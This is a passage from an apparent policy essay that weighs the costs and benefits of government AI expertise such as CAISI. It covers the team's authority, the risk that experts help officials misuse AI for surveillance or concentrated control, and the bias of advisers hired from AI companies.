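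But a researcher who persuades the government that a model is dangerous might do more good than one more member of a company's safety team. Agencies can also recruit security engineers, biologists and people who now work on making AI more capable. Where hiring would still take people from company safety teams, the government could instead pay for safety work inside the companies, as the Institute for Progress has suggested.

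Experts without authority may not change decisions. CAISI's tests, for example, had little effect on the decision about Anthropic's models. If officials ignored the team half the time and the benefits in the table fell by half, the team would only break even in the government-led project scenario, and its yearly loss in the plateau scenario would grow to $200 million.

Supporters can reply that expertise should come first because it takes years to build, while a president can grant authority in an afternoon. But presidents can't be relied on to grant the authority later, which weakens this argument. The direct line to a senior official that the Institute for Progress wants for CAISI would cost almost nothing, so Congress and the White House have little reason to wait until CAISI expands.

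A capable team can also do harm. It could help an administration use AI for surveillance or propaganda, or find technical reasons for a decision that officials had already made on political grounds. In a government-led project, it could help a few people gain control of extremely powerful AI. The benefit in that row of the table would then be negative, and experts would not help in every future.

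However, a government that wants to misuse AI could hire contractors to do it, and permanent staff with job protection are better placed than contractors to refuse or to alert Congress. This argument applies less to recent hiring programmes, which mostly offer fixed terms, because a fellow who refuses an order is easy to replace. Ignorance about AI also has political dangers. The Institute for Progress fears that after a serious incident, leaders without a considered plan might turn to crude measures such as a ban on AI data centres.

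Experts who come from AI companies may also give biased advice. Even those with no shares and no plans to return may still share their former colleagues' views. This bias could make them too relaxed about a product they helped build, or too ready to believe that AGI is close.

Without such people, though, the government would have to rely on the companies, which have a larger stake in the answer. When the company in RAND's scenario says it has reached AGI and asks for support, a former employee of a rival is a better judge than the company's chief executive. Recruiting from many employers would reduce the bias, but that requires an office with more than two or three experts.
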